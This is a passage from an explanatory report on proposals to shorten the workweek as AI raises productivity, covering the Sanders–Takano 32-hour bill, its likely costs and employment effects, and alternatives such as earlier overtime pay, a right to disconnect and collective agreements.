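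Schor told the senators that employers would have little reason to keep people whose work was disappearing, so failing to shorten the week would "turbocharge" layoffs. She wants a gradual move to 32 hours and doubts it will happen without government action, since the five-day week has lasted 85 years.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill to move toward a 32-hour workweek on 8 September 2026. In his office's *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, Sanders presents it as a way for working families to share in the gains from AI and robots. Its supporters include the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the car workers' and service workers' unions. *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), from Takano's office, says that productivity has risen by 93.2% since 1979 and wages by 33.7%, while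 Sanders's office says that wages are lower than they were 53 years ago. The two offices must be using different measures of pay, and workers have a smaller grievance by Takano's figures.

The bill would make overtime pay start after 32 hours a week instead of 40, though people could still work 40. Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders' 32-hour workweek plan could make life 'more unaffordable'* reports that the change would take four years, with no cut in pay or benefits. Suppose a firm has four employees who each earn $1,600 for a 40-hour week and cost another $300 a week regardless of their hours. On a 32-hour week at the same pay, they would earn $50 an hour. Keeping all four at 40 hours would cost $2,400 a week in overtime, while a fifth employee working 32 hours would cost $1,900, so hiring would be cheaper. But the firm's total labour bill for the same output would still rise from $7,600 to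 $9,500, or 25%, and it might produce less instead.

Productivity growth would cover part of that. At 2.1% a year, output per hour would rise by 8.7% over the four years. Even if workers got no raises, labour costs per unit of output would be about 15% higher. In Portugal, a 6% rise in hourly pay went with 2% fewer jobs. At that ratio, the United States would have about 5% fewer jobs. This estimate is very rough, because no law that researchers have studied cut the week by a fifth so quickly. A phase-in of 11 years would cost much less.

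The bill also leaves out the many salaried managers and professionals who are exempt from overtime pay. If AI lengthens the week mainly through their unpaid work, extending overtime pay to more of them would do more than lowering the threshold for everyone else.

Baker favours a smaller step. He would start overtime pay at 34 or 36 hours, raise the premium from 50% to 75% and require at least two weeks' vacation. He also criticises the income tax exemption for the overtime premium, which encourages long weeks. Matching the output of a 40-hour week in 36 hours requires 11% more output per hour, which would take about seven years at the growth rate the Congressional Budget Office forecasts. Baker doubts that AI will bring a productivity boom, and argues that if it does, the country already has the tools to deal with it.

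His claim that 20% fewer hours would mean roughly 20% more jobs is weaker, as he partly admits. In France and Portugal, shorter weeks at the same pay did not add jobs. His argument might hold better in a boom that was already destroying jobs, because a shorter week could prevent layoffs. Nobody has tested a reform in those conditions.

### Objections from employers and from workers

David McIntosh, president of the conservative Club for Growth, told Fox Business that under the 32-hour bill workers could lose jobs and benefits and life could become less affordable. The French and Portuguese results support him on jobs, though the losses were a few per cent, for cuts in hours about half as large as the bill's. They support him less on prices, because Asai and colleagues found no sign that Portuguese firms passed the higher cost on to customers.

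In South Korea, a research body of the Chamber of Commerce and Industry argues that productivity must rise before working hours fall. Asia Business Daily's *Korean Labor Productivity Lags Behind Advanced Economies* reports the body's estimate that the average Korean worker produced $65,000 in 2023, about half the figure for Belgium or Iceland, which have introduced four-day weeks. The chamber has a reasonable point about the order, but its figures don't show that a poorer country cannot afford shorter hours, and Korean factories produced more per worker after the last cut in working hours.

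Other critics doubt that people want more free time. Econlib's *AI, Technology, and Work* argues that human wants have no limit, so people will use the hours that AI frees to work towards satisfying new ones. That would make s low, but the American lottery results are evidence against this. Still, some people do want to work more hours. An employer who faces overtime pay from the thirty-third hour will offer fewer long shifts, and a warehouse worker who relied on them could lose income unless the rise in her basic pay made up for it. Sanders's office counts more than 8.5 million Americans with more than one job. Some of them would probably fill a free Friday with another shift, and their total hours would hardly fall.

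Baker replies that employers almost always decide who works overtime and can usually dismiss someone who refuses. If so, a higher premium gives many workers a choice they don't have now. Longer vacations are another compromise, because people who want more income can still work full weeks the rest of the year.

### Evenings, monitoring and bargaining

A shorter standard week does little to reduce long hours that have other causes. The table matches each cause to the rule most likely to help.

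| Why hours are long | Rule that addresses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hours cost the employer little | Overtime pay that starts earlier and covers more salaried staff | Raises labour costs |
| Colleagues expect replies in the evening | Right to disconnect | Misses work that people start themselves |
| Software tracks effort closely | Limits on monitoring | Weak evidence that monitoring lengthens hours |
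| Staff or firms compete by working longer | A cap on hours for all competitors | Hard to enforce on unrecorded work |
| Workers have few alternatives | Collective agreement | Covers only some workplaces |

A right to disconnect lets employees ignore work messages outside their hours. France has required larger companies to negotiate over it since 2017, and Australia gave employees a qualified legal right in 2024. This right suits mobile email, where colleagues came to expect replies, better than it suits AI. Staff in the Berkeley study sent evening prompts on their own initiative, and a chatbot can be used at any hour. A company could switch off its AI tools at night, but parents who prefer to finish work after their children are asleep would lose access too.

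Limits on monitoring would weaken the link between measured effort and pay. In the principal-agent model, a rule that doubled the noise in the employer's measurements would cut effort from 0.50 to 0.33, but the worker would be no better off because her pay would fall too. The rule might have other benefits, such as privacy. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues more generally that employers can use AI to control the pace of work, but that the underlying problem is their greater bargaining power.

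Collective agreements address that problem directly. Suppose the ten-person firm and its staff agree to split AI's 5% saving. Everyone works 39 hours at the same weekly pay, and the firm gets 2.6% more output than before AI. But the saving is hard to measure. Staff estimates can be badly wrong, as the METR experiment with software developers showed, and people who expect to give up half of the time they save may not report it. The two sides could avoid having to measure the saving by agreeing on a date and a number of hours, and reviewing both after a year. The Portuguese firms that shortened the week by agreement did much the same without AI.
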